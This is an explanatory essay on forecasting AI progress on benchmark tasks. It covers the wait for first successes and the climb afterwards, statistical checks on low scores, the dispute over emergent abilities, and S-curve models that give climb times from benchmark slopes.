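# Forecasting AI progress on a task before and after the first successes

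## Two forecasting questions: how fast AI will improve, and when it will begin

To forecast AI progress on a task, forecasters have to predict when AI systems will begin to succeed at it and how fast they will improve after that. Once systems succeed some of the time, forecasters can estimate the rate of improvement by extending the trend in past scores, but while every system still fails, they have no such trend to help them predict when the first success will come.

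Kevin Weil led OpenAI's science programme until he left the company in April 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). In a talk to start-up founders, he gave a rule of thumb for how fast AI improves at a task (a16z speedrun, *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*). At first, he said, models cannot do the task at all. Then they can just barely do it, succeeding on perhaps 5 or 10% of attempts. Six to twelve months later, they are so good at it that he would always use AI for it. In terms of test scores, he said, "you go very quickly from zero to 5 or 10% to 60 or 80%."

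The six to twelve months apply only to the climb from 5 or 10% upwards. Weil also called the earlier step, from nothing to the first weak successes, quick, but he didn't say how long it takes. He had given the same rule, without percentages, in OpenAI's November 2025 podcast *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead*, as a lesson from about a year and a half at the company. He listed no supporting cases, but the rule can be checked against the published scores of AI systems.

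Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, addressed the other question in March 2025. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two methods of forecasting. The first extends the trend in what AI systems have been able to do. The second estimates how hard a task is to automate from more basic facts, such as how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists for the task and how expensive it is to tell a system whether it has succeeded. Erdil claims that extending trends is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does "at some minimal level of competence". For tasks that AI cannot do at all, or does only very poorly, he considers the second method much better, and he starts from the resources the brain uses.

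Erdil gives no percentage for the boundary between the two groups of tasks. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts might count as minimally competent or as very poor, so the tasks in Weil's rule are close to the boundary. A more useful boundary is the first threshold, where systems succeed at a task repeatedly and clearly above chance, but still rarely. Even this threshold can be hard to recognize from outside. Weil remarked in the podcast that people struggle to tell a problem with a low pass rate from one that is too hard. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, a user who tries three times has about a one in seven chance of seeing it succeed, and may well conclude that the model cannot solve it.

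### What the scores measure

Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The Remote Labor Index, for example, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered, and a system's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

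The frontier score is the best score any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. On the Remote Labor Index, it was 2.5% at launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that it then rose to 4.17% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and to 16.1% with Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the launch to October 2025 and the 16.1% result to July 2026.

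The meaning of a low score depends on the chance level, the score that guessing alone would earn. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the chance level is 25%, so a system that scores 27% may only be guessing. Tasks on the Remote Labor Index, such as producing an acceptable architectural drawing, cannot be done by guessing, so even a score of a few per cent reflects real successes.

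At the other end of the scale, a benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to its ceiling that they can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half showed saturation. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap (the amount it would vary through chance in a finite test). The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error.

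For example, the best model might score 92% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best 88%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. The standard error is then about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42, and the index is about 0.84, which they class as high.

The index alone does not show that systems have mastered a benchmark, because models can also bunch together at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a new type of model may end it. A benchmark can also be saturated when the best models score below 100% or below human performance. Forecasters cannot use a saturated benchmark to measure further improvement, even if systems are still getting better at the kind of work it was meant to represent.

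A different measure, the time horizon, avoids some of this. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it mainly from software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long human experts need for each task, usually by paying experts to attempt it. It then fits a curve that relates a model's probability of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%, for a stricter standard).

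A two-hour time horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long the model can work on its own, as people often assume. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Success also varies a good deal among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

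Models may score zero on week-long tasks even while the length of task they can complete grows from minutes to hours. Time horizons measure that length, so they can provide a trend to forecast from when the score on week-long tasks cannot. Extending the trend to a week assumes that week-long tasks are harder versions of the shorter ones and don't require an ability that the shorter ones never test. In addition, METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

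### Waiting time and climbing time

A forecast of when AI will be good at a task is the sum of the waiting time, until AI systems pass the first threshold, and the climbing time, from that threshold to a stated high score such as 75%. Weil's six to twelve months is an estimate of climbing time. Erdil's argument for reasoning from difficulty is mainly about waiting time.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-1 illustrates the difference. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The chance level is practically zero, because filling in a three-by-three grid at random from ten colours has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

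ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI's models therefore made little progress for about four years, then gained more than 70 percentage points in the roughly seven months after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

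A forecaster who drew a straight line through the two scores available in mid-2024, 0% and 5%, would have expected gains of 1.25 percentage points a year. At that pace, reaching 75.7% would have taken more than 56 years. Erdil objects to this kind of calculation on the grounds that benchmark scores are not linear functions of time.

Two details complicate the comparison. First, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize could not tell how much of the gain came from that training because it had not tested a version without it. Second, the comparison depends on which systems are counted. *ARC-AGI-1* was also used in open competitions, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the 2020 winner scored 20% with program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. The best score of any system was still around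 34% in early 2024 and rose to 55.5% in that year's competition, shortly before the o3 preview.

The frontier score includes every AI system. Systems had passed the first threshold by 2020, soon after the benchmark appeared in 2019, and then needed more than four years to get from 20% to about 76%. (The competition and o3 results come from different hidden sets of tasks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.) On this benchmark, language models therefore had a longer wait and a shorter climb than AI systems as a whole, so any estimate of waiting or climbing time has to specify the systems as well as the task.

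The wait for the first successes also adds more uncertainty to a forecast than the climb that follows. Suppose the climb on some task will take six to twelve months, as Weil would expect, and the wait could be anywhere from one to fifteen years. A high score would then arrive between 1.5 and 16 years from now, and the climb accounts for only half a year of that range. Once the first successes arrive, most of the uncertainty is gone, but a short climb leaves little time to prepare.

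### Learning from past cases

Estimates of either quantity usually rely on comparisons with other tasks. A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, and a base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in those cases. According to Collins's *The outside view*, Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman recommended in 2003 choosing a reference class, finding out how its outcomes were distributed, and then deciding where the present case belongs in that distribution. For a task on which the frontier score has just reached 5%, the reference class might be all benchmarks that once stood at 5%, and the base rate might be the share of them that reached 60% within a year.

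Weil's rule is an informal base rate of this sort. Its reference class is whatever he saw at OpenAI over a couple of years, presumably weighted towards tasks that OpenAI was trying to improve. Another forecaster might use all benchmarks, or only those that resemble paid work, and could get a different number from each. ARC-AGI-1 would count as a climb of seven months in one such class and of more than four years in another.

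A base rate is also only a starting point. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses the example of North Korean missile tests. A forecaster might start from a 5% chance that the country will test an intercontinental missile next year, but that probability isn't fixed, because political decisions determine whether a test happens. Progress on an AI task similarly depends on factors that may differ from past cases, including how much effort developers put into it.

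### Two ways to go wrong

A forecaster who only extends AI's present abilities will miss the tasks it has not begun to do. Erdil gives several examples. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could perform only what a programmer could specify in advance, which was a fair description of much software at the time. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It left out question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, which had become some of the most prominent uses of AI by 2025.

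The same issue affects economic forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect roughly 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, and about 23% of those would be worth automating. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, and automation would cut their cost by around 15%, for a gain of less than 1%. Erdil accepts this figure as reasonable for better language models, but objects that ten years is long enough for AI to take on tasks it could not do at all in 2024. Acemoglu in effect assumes a waiting time of more than ten years for all of those tasks.

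Some trends in AI progress have been regular enough to use for forecasting, so such failures don't show that it is unpredictable everywhere. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Erdil endorses extending trends in many other fields, but objects to relying on that method alone for AI.

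Remote work has moved from one situation to the other since March 2025, when Erdil used it as an example of a task that had no good benchmark and on which AI systems would have done very poorly if one had existed. The Remote Labor Index appeared seven months later, and by July 2026 the best AI score on it had passed the 5 to 10% range in Weil's rule. Taken literally, the rule would put the score at 60 to 80% by about mid-2027. That could be wrong, but a forecaster who ignored the scores and treated freelance work as a task with no successes would have no reason to expect such scores in 2027 rather than 2040.

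## How to tell that the first threshold has been passed

A low score above zero can come from guessing, luck on a small test or real ability, so forecasters need to check a first success before they measure later progress from it. A system can also score zero on a task it can do if the test presents the task badly.

### Correcting for guessing

On a test where guessing earns points, the raw score overstates what a system knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance level is g, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

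k = (s − g)/(1 − g).

On a four-option test, the guessing rate g is 25%, so a raw score of 32.5% corresponds to a corrected score of 10% (7.5 divided by 75). The model probably knows only one answer in ten, although it gets about a third of them right.

The formula assumes that a model either can identify the correct answer or guesses blindly. A model that ruled out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it could not identify the correct answer to any question.

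Corrected scores can also be negative, which usually points to a problem with the answer format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, retrained small language models partly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Many of the models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't produce answers in the multiple-choice format. If such a model learns only the format, its raw score rises from 0 to 25%, but its corrected score rises from −33% to only zero.

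### Allowing for small samples

Early successes are few by definition, so luck has a large effect on them. If a model solves 2 of 50 tasks, its score is 4%, but its true success rate could be quite different. The usual textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, and a negative success rate makes no sense. The Wilson interval works better at such low rates. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its limits are

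[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 successes in 50, it runs from about 1% to 13%. The model might therefore be well short of the 5 to 10% from which Weil's rule starts, or already past it.

A model with a true success rate of 6% would fail all of 50 independent attempts about 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 50 does not rule out a rate near 6%.

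When guessing is possible, forecasters can compute the confidence interval for the raw score and then correct both ends for guessing. If a model answers 65 of 200 four-option questions correctly, its score is 32.5% and the interval runs from 26.4% to 39.3%, or from about 2% to 19% after correction, so the model is probably doing better than chance. If it gets the same score by answering 13 of 40 questions correctly, the uncorrected interval runs from 20% to 48%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing.

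Frontier scores need more caution because each one is the best of many results. A model that only guesses has about an 18% chance of getting at least 13 of those 40 questions right. If 20 such models took the test and guessed independently, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them got 13 or more right.

Guessing does not help on the Remote Labor Index. The 2.5% at launch was 6 projects, with an interval of about 1% to 5%. The later 4.17% was 10 projects, and the four extra could easily be luck. The rise to 16.1% is much too large to be luck.

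All of these intervals assume that the attempts are independent. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), a study of how models judge whether evidence is sufficient, warns that the 40 outputs rated in each experimental condition were repeated runs of only eight task templates, and that a Wilson interval does not account for this clustering. In the extreme case, where a model either always succeeds or always fails on a given template, five successes in 40 outputs would amount to one success in eight, and the interval would widen from 5–26% to 2–47%.

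### Checking that successes repeat

A second run of the test is an easy safeguard against a lucky result. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 9% chance of solving at least two of 50 tasks in one run. The chance that it does so in both of two independent runs is below 1%.

It is better still to repeat the test with new tasks, because a model may have seen the old ones, or developers may have chosen their methods to suit them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes how this matters for Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions, where guessing earns 50%. That would be a corrected score of about 10%, but the advantage disappeared on the separate test set.

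Repeated runs also show how the successes are distributed across tasks. A model that solves the same two of 50 tasks every time and never solves the others has an average score of 4%, but those two tasks may be much easier than the rest. A model with a 4% chance of solving each task has the same average, but all 50 tasks are within its reach, and it would have an even chance of solving any one of them in 17 independent attempts. The second pattern is better evidence that AI systems have begun to do this kind of work.

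### Prompts, tools and question formats

A model may fail at a task because the tester prompted it badly, and a new prompt can later reveal that the model was able to do the task all along. In that case, the wait for the first success ended when the developer released the model. A forecaster who dates it from the discovery of the prompt will overestimate the wait and underestimate how long performance took to climb afterward.

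But better prompts do not help every model. Chain-of-thought prompting, an early method, leads a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In results collected by Wei and colleagues, it improved performance on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ arithmetic operations or more, which then meant roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A tester who tried the method on a smaller model would have learned little about what a larger one could do with it.

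Access to tools can also affect whether a model passes the threshold. Wei and colleagues restrict their conclusion about the model size needed for MMLU to models that cannot retrieve information from an external source. A model that can look up facts may pass at a smaller size, so the date of a first success applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools.

The format of the questions also affects when a model appears to pass the threshold. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a language model became competent at different kinds of question during training. The model could complete sentences and fill in blanks after 70,000 training steps, and answer open questions after 85,000. Multiple-choice questions took 99,000 steps, and negated multiple-choice questions took 868,000. A tester who used only the negated form would have concluded that the model acquired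 its abilities much later than it did.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In 2022, many researchers believed that language models acquired some abilities suddenly as developers made them larger. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. In their eight examples, which included arithmetic, unscrambling words and the MMLU benchmark, scores stayed close to chance until training computation reached a critical amount, then rose well above chance. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

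Three-digit addition is a typical case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Researchers also struggled to explain the failures. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model might have failed at Word in Context because of its design. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and about three times as many parameters, later scored above chance without the design changes they had proposed.

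In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. They argued that the models were improving smoothly and that the scoring rules produced the jumps. If a task needs L correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it completes the task is p^L. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a partly correct answer, so it stays near zero until p is quite high. For a task that needs ten correct steps, the figures are:

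| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On tasks that require ten correct steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to its score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds about 32. Small samples make the jump look even sharper. A model with 60% accuracy per step has about a 74% chance of failing all of 50 such tasks, so a tester would probably report a score of zero for a model that gets most steps right.

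The same reasoning explains much of the apparent jump in three-digit addition. If a sum is correct only when all three digits are correct, and errors are independent, then scores of 1, 8 and 80% imply accuracies per digit of about 22, 43 and 93%. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is also much larger than the one before it. For each doubling in model size, the score on whole sums rose by about 6 points in the first step and 19 in the second. The implied accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then 13, so it shows no sudden acceleration.

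Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the abrupt improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict score but generated more test questions, even the smallest models performed above chance. They also reviewed claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them relied on exact matches or multiple-choice scores.

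In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that emergent abilities "may not be" a fundamental property of larger models. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The arithmetic doesn't support such a general claim, because it shows only that a scoring rule can create a jump, and other jumps may have a different cause. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. If a model's errors are concentrated in a few difficult tasks, or if it notices and corrects its mistakes, it can complete more tasks than the formula predicts.

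### Training on the test task

MMLU does not fit the scoring explanation well. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) rescored it with the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Performance still improved sharply between 10²² and 10²³ training operations. They traced much of this improvement to how much models had trained on the kind of task in the test. This differs from cheating, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves.

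The study covered 56 base models, which had not been further trained to act as assistants, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training before testing it. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference between them disappeared. This suggests that the newer models had already received similar training.

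Two further experiments indicate that the practice mostly taught models to handle multiple-choice questions. In the first, the researchers gave the MMLU questions without listing the options, and took the option the model rated the most likely continuation as its answer. The newer models then lost their lead. The second experiment used two other tests that are normally scored this way. The newer models had no lead on these tests until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

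With practice, models also began to succeed at a lower level of training computation. The researchers fitted a curve in which the score stays at the chance level until training computation reaches a certain amount, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. Without extra practice, the rise on MMLU began at about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, it began at about 6 × 10²⁰, or roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line on the logarithmic scale also explained 95% of the variation in scores after practice, compared with 63% without it.

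The date of a first success therefore depends partly on which tasks developers choose to train models for. Training for a neglected task could bring its first threshold forward by years without any general advance in AI. But the method requires plenty of suitable practice data, which may not exist for tasks such as running a long research project. The results are also limited to models released by 2024 and to short questions with answers that are easy to check.

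### Abilities that appear at random times

Two sets of experiments have found jumps that neither all-or-nothing scoring nor a lack of practice explains. Both varied the random initialisation, which sets the starting values of a model's parameters before training. Developers of large models rarely repeat a training run with a different initialisation because of the cost, so they seldom see how much the starting values affect the outcome.

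Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 initialisations at each model size. At many sizes, the results formed separate clusters of models that had learned to add longer numbers and models that had failed. The share of successful runs increased gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if the run at one size failed and the run at the next size succeeded.

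The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. They also appeared on MMLU, in the models that Zhao and colleagues had partly retrained. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU-style questions, some of the 80 versions of a model with half a billion parameters stayed near 0%, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All versions of a model three times as large scored around or above chance. Much of the jump in the smaller models was therefore from unusable answers to usable guesses. This change was real, but a forecaster should not count it as a first success at answering the questions.

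*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when abilities appear during training. It uses Pythia language models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten initialisations of each. The tasks are simple, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The paper counts an ability as present once the model gives the correct next word or symbol the highest probability.

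All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, but some smaller models never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. The change was abrupt even on a continuous measure. The probability of the correct answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two saved copies, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

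Baherwani and colleagues also found what had changed inside the models. Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of a text the model uses to predict the next word. When an ability appeared, several heads had just learned a pattern that the task required, such as looking back to the previous occurrence of a symbol. Copying these patterns from the model just after the jump into the version just before it recovered most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the patterns caused it.

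These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether larger models acquire more complex abilities in the same way. If they do, the timing of a first success will depend partly on luck, and an earlier forecast can at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability.

### Artefacts of scoring and real changes

Forecasters can check whether a threshold is an artefact by rescoring the same answers with partial credit and adding more test questions. If weaker models then show steady progress below the threshold, the scoring rule created the jump, as it did in GPT-3's arithmetic results. Such thresholds are easier to forecast than they look, because accuracy on individual steps can show a trend while the official score is still zero.

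An all-or-nothing score can be the right measure of a program's value even if it is a poor measure of progress, since a client who needs a working program may have no use for one in which nine of the ten parts work. Some tasks may also be impossible to break down into steps. Slides from a 2026 Stanford seminar express doubt that many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on a model's accuracy on each word.

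A jump is real if it persists under a continuous measure and coincides with a change in the model's internal workings. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases with such an internal reorganisation, whether the score changes suddenly or gradually. The repetition task in the Pythia models comes closest to that standard. Learning to answer in multiple-choice format is also a real change, but in a different ability from the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

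Most benchmarks combine many skills, which makes a jump in any one of them harder to see. Baherwani and colleagues cite a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues that models learn each skill abruptly, but their overall performance improves smoothly because they learn many skills at different times. A rise from 0 to 5% on a broad benchmark may therefore mean that a model has fully learned a few of the skills and has not begun to learn the others.

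## Why scores tend to climb quickly after the first successes

Once AI systems have passed the first threshold on a benchmark, their scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A common explanation is that most of a benchmark's tasks fall within a limited range of difficulty. Models too weak for that range fail almost everything, but as their ability moves through it, they begin to solve many tasks within a short time.

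Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) express this idea as an equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. With an estimate of how fast AI is improving, the equation gives the time a climb in scores should take.

### The equation behind the S-curve

Ho and colleagues start from the assumption that a model's score rises in a straight line as its ability increases, except that it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. They expect the changes at the two ends to be gradual, so they replace the line and its sharp corners with a smooth curve:

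score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the capability score, which measures the model's overall ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%. If the slope is 4, the same two models score 98% and 2%.

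The equation is easier to use in terms of log-odds. If p is the score, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D).

The left side, called the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It is −2.2 at a score of 10% (one success for every nine failures), 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. Each extra unit of capability adds α to the log-odds, whether the score is near 0% or near 50%. Plotted against capability, the log-odds therefore form a straight line and the score forms an S-curve.

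### Fitting the curve to benchmark results

Nobody can measure capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a computer to find the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method could also compare models that had no benchmark in common.

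The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65.

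The fit did not use release dates, so it did not assume that capability rises steadily over time. When Ho and colleagues plotted the best models by date, they found that capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The S-curve fits most scores fairly well. It explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers also tried the original straight line with sharp corners. It fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, and predicted withheld data about as well in cross-validation. With either shape, the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

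### How long a climb takes

If capability grows by r units a year, the log-odds grow by αr a year. The time a frontier score needs to get from p to q is therefore

[log-odds(q) − log-odds(p)]/(αr).

A rise in score from 10% to 90% is a gain of 4.39 log-odds units. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, that rise would take two years on a benchmark with a slope of 4 and one year on one with a slope of 8.

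The table shows the second case, starting from a score of 1%. The ratio of successes to failures triples every three months.

| Months since a score of 1% | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 9 | 21% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 18 | 88% |
| 21 | 96% |

Capability grows at a constant rate, but the score gains only 7 percentage points in the first six months and about 63 in the next nine. In log-odds, the rise from 1% to 10% is about as large as the rise from 50% to 92%. Someone who watches only the percentage will therefore underestimate early progress, even on tasks without the many steps that held down scores in the ten-step example.

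How slow the start looks depends on which curve is fitted. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, on which going from 1% to 10% takes only about a fifth as much extra capability as going from 50% to 92%. Both shapes fit the data about equally well, so the evidence for a rapid climb through the middle is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape at the bottom.

Low scores on small tests also make it hard to tell how far scores have climbed. If a model solves 2 of 50 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%, a range of 2.7 log-odds units. If the log-odds on that benchmark rise by 3 units a year, this range represents almost 11 months of progress. For a model that solves 25 of the 50, the interval represents only about four and a half months.

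### What Weil's rule requires

The slowest climb that fits Weil's rule is from 10% to 60% in a year, which raises the log-odds by 2.6 units. The fastest is from 5% to 80% in six months, a rate of 8.7 units a year. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the benchmark's slope must be between about 4.7 and 15.8 to fit the rule.

Ho and colleagues do not list the slopes they fitted, but Epoch AI has since published two. It maintains a version of the capability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses a different scale from the paper's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper equals roughly 24 ECI points.

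Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. ARC-AGI, the set of grid puzzles on which o3's score jumped, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. On the paper's scale, the slopes are about 5.0 and 1.9, so ARC-AGI is just steep enough for Weil's rule and WeirdML is much too shallow.

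We can estimate slopes for two mathematics benchmarks from the scores Epoch AI published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which contains much harder problems, they scored 1% and 25%. These estimates are rough because each uses only two models.

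The next table uses the frontier's growth of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI measured it.

| Benchmark | Slope per ECI point | Log-odds units a year | 10% to 60% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | about 0.22 | 3.1 | 10 months | 17 months |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 2.9 | 11 months | 18 months |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | about 0.17 | 2.4 | 13 months | 22 months |
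| WeirdML | 0.08 | 1.1 | 28 months | 47 months |

On the three steeper benchmarks, a climb from 10% to 60% should take about a year, in line with the slow end of Weil's rule. None is close to the fast end, which would require a slope of about 0.62.

Some scores have climbed faster. OpenAI's models rose from 5% to 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in about seven months, a rate of 7 log-odds units a year, which is more than twice the rate in the table. Developers release models at intervals, so a single release can bring much more progress than the yearly average suggests. The o3 preview was also trained on the benchmark's public tasks, which may have raised its score more than its general ability.

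### Why some benchmarks are steeper than others

How quickly a score climbs depends mainly on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If a model solves every task below a certain difficulty and fails all the others, its score is the share of tasks below that level. When most tasks are of medium difficulty, the score then follows an S-curve as the model improves. Going from 10% to 90% means solving the middle 80% of tasks, which takes less time if they are similar in difficulty.

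A benchmark designer therefore faces a trade-off, which the blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates with a test of 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widely keeps the test useful for longer, but leaves few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier.

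Task length is a concrete measure of difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so steady growth in capability corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

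Suppose the middle 80% of a benchmark's tasks take skilled humans between 30 minutes and four hours. That range is a factor of 8, or three doublings. If length alone determines difficulty, a time horizon that doubles every four months will cross the range in a year, and the score will rise from 10% to 90%. If the range is instead 15 minutes to 16 hours, which is a factor of 64, or six doublings, the same climb takes two years.

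The same calculation shows which benchmarks should follow Weil's rule. If the task lengths give the kind of S-curve that Ho and colleagues use, the longest task in the middle 80% must be about 33 times as long as the shortest for the slowest climb that fits the rule, and only about 3 times as long for the fastest. A collection of small programming exercises could meet that condition, but a benchmark that mixes ten-minute tasks with projects of several weeks would not.

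Length is only part of what makes a task difficult, however. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that a model can always succeed at some tasks of a given length and always fail at others. When this happens, difficulty varies more than length does, and scores take longer to climb than we would expect from length alone.

The tasks may also fall into separate groups. If half of them take ten minutes and the other half a week, the score could rise quickly to 50% and then stay there until models can do week-long work. A forecaster should check which tasks the models solved and how much harder the next ones are before applying the formula.

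### When one number does not describe a model's ability

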